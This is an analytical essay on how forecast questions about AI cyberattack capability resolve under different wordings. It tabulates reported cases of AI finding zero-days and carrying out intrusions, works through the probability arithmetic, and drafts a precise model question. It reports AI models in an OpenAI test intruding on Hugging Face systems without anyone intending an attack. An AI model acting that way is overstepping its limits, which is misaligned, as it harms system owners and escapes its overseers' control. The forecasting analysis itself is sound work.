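Governments also make forecasts, usually without saying what would settle them. In its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027" and stated that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

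"Unlikely" stands for a range of probabilities on a standard government scale, so one such attack would count against the judgement without refuting it. The sentence about skilled attackers has no such hedge. "To 2027" could also mean up to either the start or the end of that year.

The judgement held up well at first. The International AI Safety Report said in early 2026 that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. GTG-1002 was already public, so the report evidently did not count it as such an attack. The report also described agents that lost track of what they were doing and could not recover from simple errors, but a few months later JADEPUFFER's agent was fixing its own errors.

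Each of the main cases since then falls short on a different word of the forecast. JADEPUFFER may have been fully automated, but it discarded the decryption key, a basic mistake for an extortion attack that makes it hard to call "advanced". The Hugging Face intrusion was more advanced, but it came from an OpenAI test and nobody intended an attack. Google's exploit_agent automated the work only up to the point of entry, which may not be "end-to-end". The NCSC could therefore still defend its judgement in December 2026, though the claim that skilled people must stay in the loop looks weaker. No official verdict is on record.

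The forecast also depended on the speed of progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over the 19 months from the NCSC's judgement to December 2026, task length would grow about fivefold at the slower rate and about sixteenfold at the faster one.

### The same events under five wordings

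The next two tables apply five question wordings to the main documented events. Three of the wordings are versions of "AI finds real zero-days", and two are versions of "AI carries out an intrusion". "Disputed" means that reasonable resolvers could disagree or that there is too little public evidence to decide.

| Discovery | AI finds an unknown flaw in real code | AI gets credit for a CVE in released software | AI finds a zero-day in released software and exploits it, with defences on and no human help |
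|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, SQLite, October 2024 | Yes: the developers did not know of it | No: no official release contained the flaw | No: no official release contained the flaw |
| Big Sleep, WebKit, November 2025 | Yes: Apple had to fix it | Yes: Apple named only the agent | No: Apple's notes describe no exploit |
| XBOW, Microsoft, March 2026 | Yes: Microsoft had to fix it | Yes: Microsoft credited XBOW | Disputed: the human role and the defences are unclear |
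| Mythos Preview, FreeBSD, April 2026 | Yes: it was new to the maintainers | Disputed: a company's own account may not count as credit | Disputed: resolvers may differ on how well defended the target was |
| OpenAI models, JFrog Artifactory, August 2026 | Yes: nine zero-days | Disputed: it depends on the credit lines | Disputed: it depends on exploits and human help |
| Astra, an operating system, September 2026 | Yes: several zero-days | Disputed: OpenAI withheld the product's name | Yes: experts could not give it ideas |

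The Artifactory row comes from OECD's *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents. The entry gives the number of flaws but doesn't explain how the models found them. Official summaries can present a resolver with a similar difficulty. For example, NCSC NZ's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* attributes to Anthropic the claim that Mythos Preview can turn zero-days into working exploits, so it is not independent confirmation.

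| Intrusion | AI does most of the hands-on work | An attacker's AI completes the intrusion with nobody steering it or approving steps |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Yes: 80 to 90%, by Anthropic's estimate | No: people approved the major stages |
| JADEPUFFER, July 2026 | Yes: the agent wrote and corrected its own code | Disputed: Sysdig could not see whether anyone supervised it |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes: about 17,600 actions | No: there was no attacker |
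| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Disputed: its role after entry is unclear | Disputed: a person may have taken over after entry |

A question about AI vulnerability discovery would first have resolved yes in October 2024, or in November 2025 if it required the AI to be credited with finding a flaw in released software. If the AI must also write the exploit unaided, the date is September 2026, or April 2026 if the resolver accepts the FreeBSD case. The wording can therefore move the date by up to 23 months. A question that closed at the end of 2025 would have resolved yes under the first two wordings and no under the third.

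For intrusions, the looser wording gives November 2025. The stricter wording gives July 2026 if JADEPUFFER counts, November if only exploit_agent does, and no date yet if neither does. The table lists disclosure dates. GTG-1002 was active in September 2025, so a question that closed that October would have resolved no even though the event had already happened.

The Hugging Face case fails the stricter test only because it requires an attacker. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* has almost the opposite condition, that a deployed AI system does this "without direct human intent to cause a major breach". In February 2026 its five traders gave this a 60% chance by the end of 2045. Something very close to it happened five months later. The resolver would still have to decide whether models running in a company's test were "deployed", and no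 resolution is on record.

### The arithmetic of an ambiguous question

Suppose a question asks whether AI will "autonomously hack" a booking company like Kennelbook's vendor. On a broad reading, people may approve the major steps. On a strict one, they may not. A forecaster thinks the event is 95% likely on the broad reading and 30% likely on the strict one, and expects the resolver to choose the broad reading with probability 0.7. The chance that the question resolves yes is:

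0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.665 + 0.09 = 0.755, or 75.5%

If *q* is the chance of the broad reading, *b* the chance of the event on that reading and *s* its chance on the strict one, the forecast is *qb* + (1 − *q*)*s*. With these figures, raising *q* by ten percentage points raises the forecast by 6.5 points, even if nothing about AI has changed.

Two forecasters with the same view of AI can therefore give very different forecasts. If both forecasters accept a 95% probability under a broad reading of the question and 30% under a narrow one, their forecasts still depend on which reading they expect the resolver to use. One who thinks a broad reading is 90% likely would forecast 88.5%, while one who thinks it is 20% likely would forecast 43%. They could argue about AI without realizing that they disagree only about how the question will be read.

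Two forecasters can also give the same probability while disagreeing about what AI will do. A second forecaster who gives the event 80% on the broad reading and 65% on the strict one, with the same 0.7 chance that the resolver uses the broad reading, also arrives at 75.5%. But this forecaster thinks a fully unattended attack is more than twice as likely as the first forecaster does.

The same formula offers one explanation for the rise of the Manifold market on CVEs. If every trader had kept the 95% and 30% estimates throughout, the price's rise from 49% to 90% would imply that the chance of a broad reading rose from 29% to 92%. The February clarification could therefore have caused the whole rise. It probably didn't, because XBOW's finding and Mythos Preview also became public before the April price, but the rise still can't be used to measure how much AI improved.

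Ambiguity also makes scores less informative about how well a forecaster understands AI. A forecast of 75.5% gets a Brier penalty of 0.57 if the resolver chooses the strict reading and the answer is no, but 0.06 if the resolver chooses the broad reading and the answer is yes.

### A model question

The following question tries to fix every condition that has caused a dispute:

*Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will an AI system find a zero-day in widely used software and write a working exploit for it, with no human help between the goal and the exploit?*

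One case must meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| System | A language model chooses the steps. Any harness is allowed, provided nobody changed it after choosing the target. |
| Human involvement | People may set the goal and choose the product. From then until the exploit works, nobody gives hints, approves steps or changes the task. A safety supervisor may watch, but stopping the run ends the attempt. |
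| Target | The product has at least a million users. The test uses the newest public release on the day the run starts, with its default defences on. |
| Novelty | Before the run, neither the maker nor any public source knew of the flaw, and nobody gave the system a related fix as a clue. |
| Effect | The exploit runs commands chosen by the tester on at least three of five fresh copies. |
| Budget | All attempts on that product, including failures, cost at most $100,000 at list prices. |
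| Evidence | By 30 June 2028 the maker confirms the flaw, and an outside evaluator who has read the full log confirms the other conditions. |
| Resolver | Three people with no bets on the question decide by majority. If the evidence leaves a condition unsettled, the answer is no. |

The novelty rule needs to specify who must be unaware of the flaw, because definitions of a zero-day differ. The glossary in the NCSC assessment, for example, applies the term to exploits of any vulnerability without a fix, which could include a flaw the maker has known about for months.

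The question sets no minimum severity score, because organisations rate the same flaw differently, and an exploit that runs chosen commands shows more directly what an attacker would gain. It also doesn't require a line crediting the AI, because the outside evaluator can get better evidence of the AI's role by reading the log.

The budget rule matters more for vulnerability searches than for many other AI forecasts, because a thousand runs may find a vulnerability that a single run would almost always miss. Ajeya Cotra acknowledged that her predictions for 2026 would need a maximum budget to be precise, but she thought this rarely mattered, since AI usually either fails at any realistic price or succeeds cheaply. She planned to settle predictions that were hard to test by asking friends who understand current AI.

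The extra six months for evidence allow for embargoes. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* noted that more than 99% of the findings claimed for Mythos Preview were still under embargo. Almost none of them would have counted under a question that required public proof by its closing date.

Applied to the events of 2026, these rules would exclude Astra's browser success because people gave the model a new task partway through. Its operating-system success might qualify if the product had enough users, the runs cost little enough and an outsider had read the log. The FreeBSD case would need the same check. A forecast question can therefore resolve "no" even though the event happened, because no evaluator was allowed to see the evidence.

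Each added rule can also exclude important events. This question would exclude the Hugging Face intrusion unless it involved a qualifying exploit. It would exclude the 271 bugs Mozilla fixed in Firefox, most of which nobody tried to exploit. It would also exclude attacks by criminals who used AI to attack hundreds of companies through a flaw the maker had already patched, even if they did more damage than any zero-day that year.

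Very narrow questions can lose their connection to the larger issue. For a "yes", Manifold's *Will GPT-5.3-Codex (or successor) independently fix a critical security vulnerability* required one named model or its direct successor to find a critical flaw in its own code or training infrastructure, fix it and validate the fix by July 2026, without human intervention. Five traders gave this a 10% chance in February 2026, and no outcome is on record. AI could have fixed thousands of critical flaws in other companies' software without affecting the answer, and outsiders would have learned of a success only if OpenAI announced it.

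A set of related questions would preserve more information than a single question. A forecasting site could ask the model question in full, then ask three more versions that each relax one condition, by dropping the exploit requirement, allowing one human approval, or permitting known flaws. If forecasters gave the full version 40% and the version without the exploit 95%, the 55-point gap would show that they doubted the AI's ability to write a qualifying exploit far more than its ability to find the flaw.
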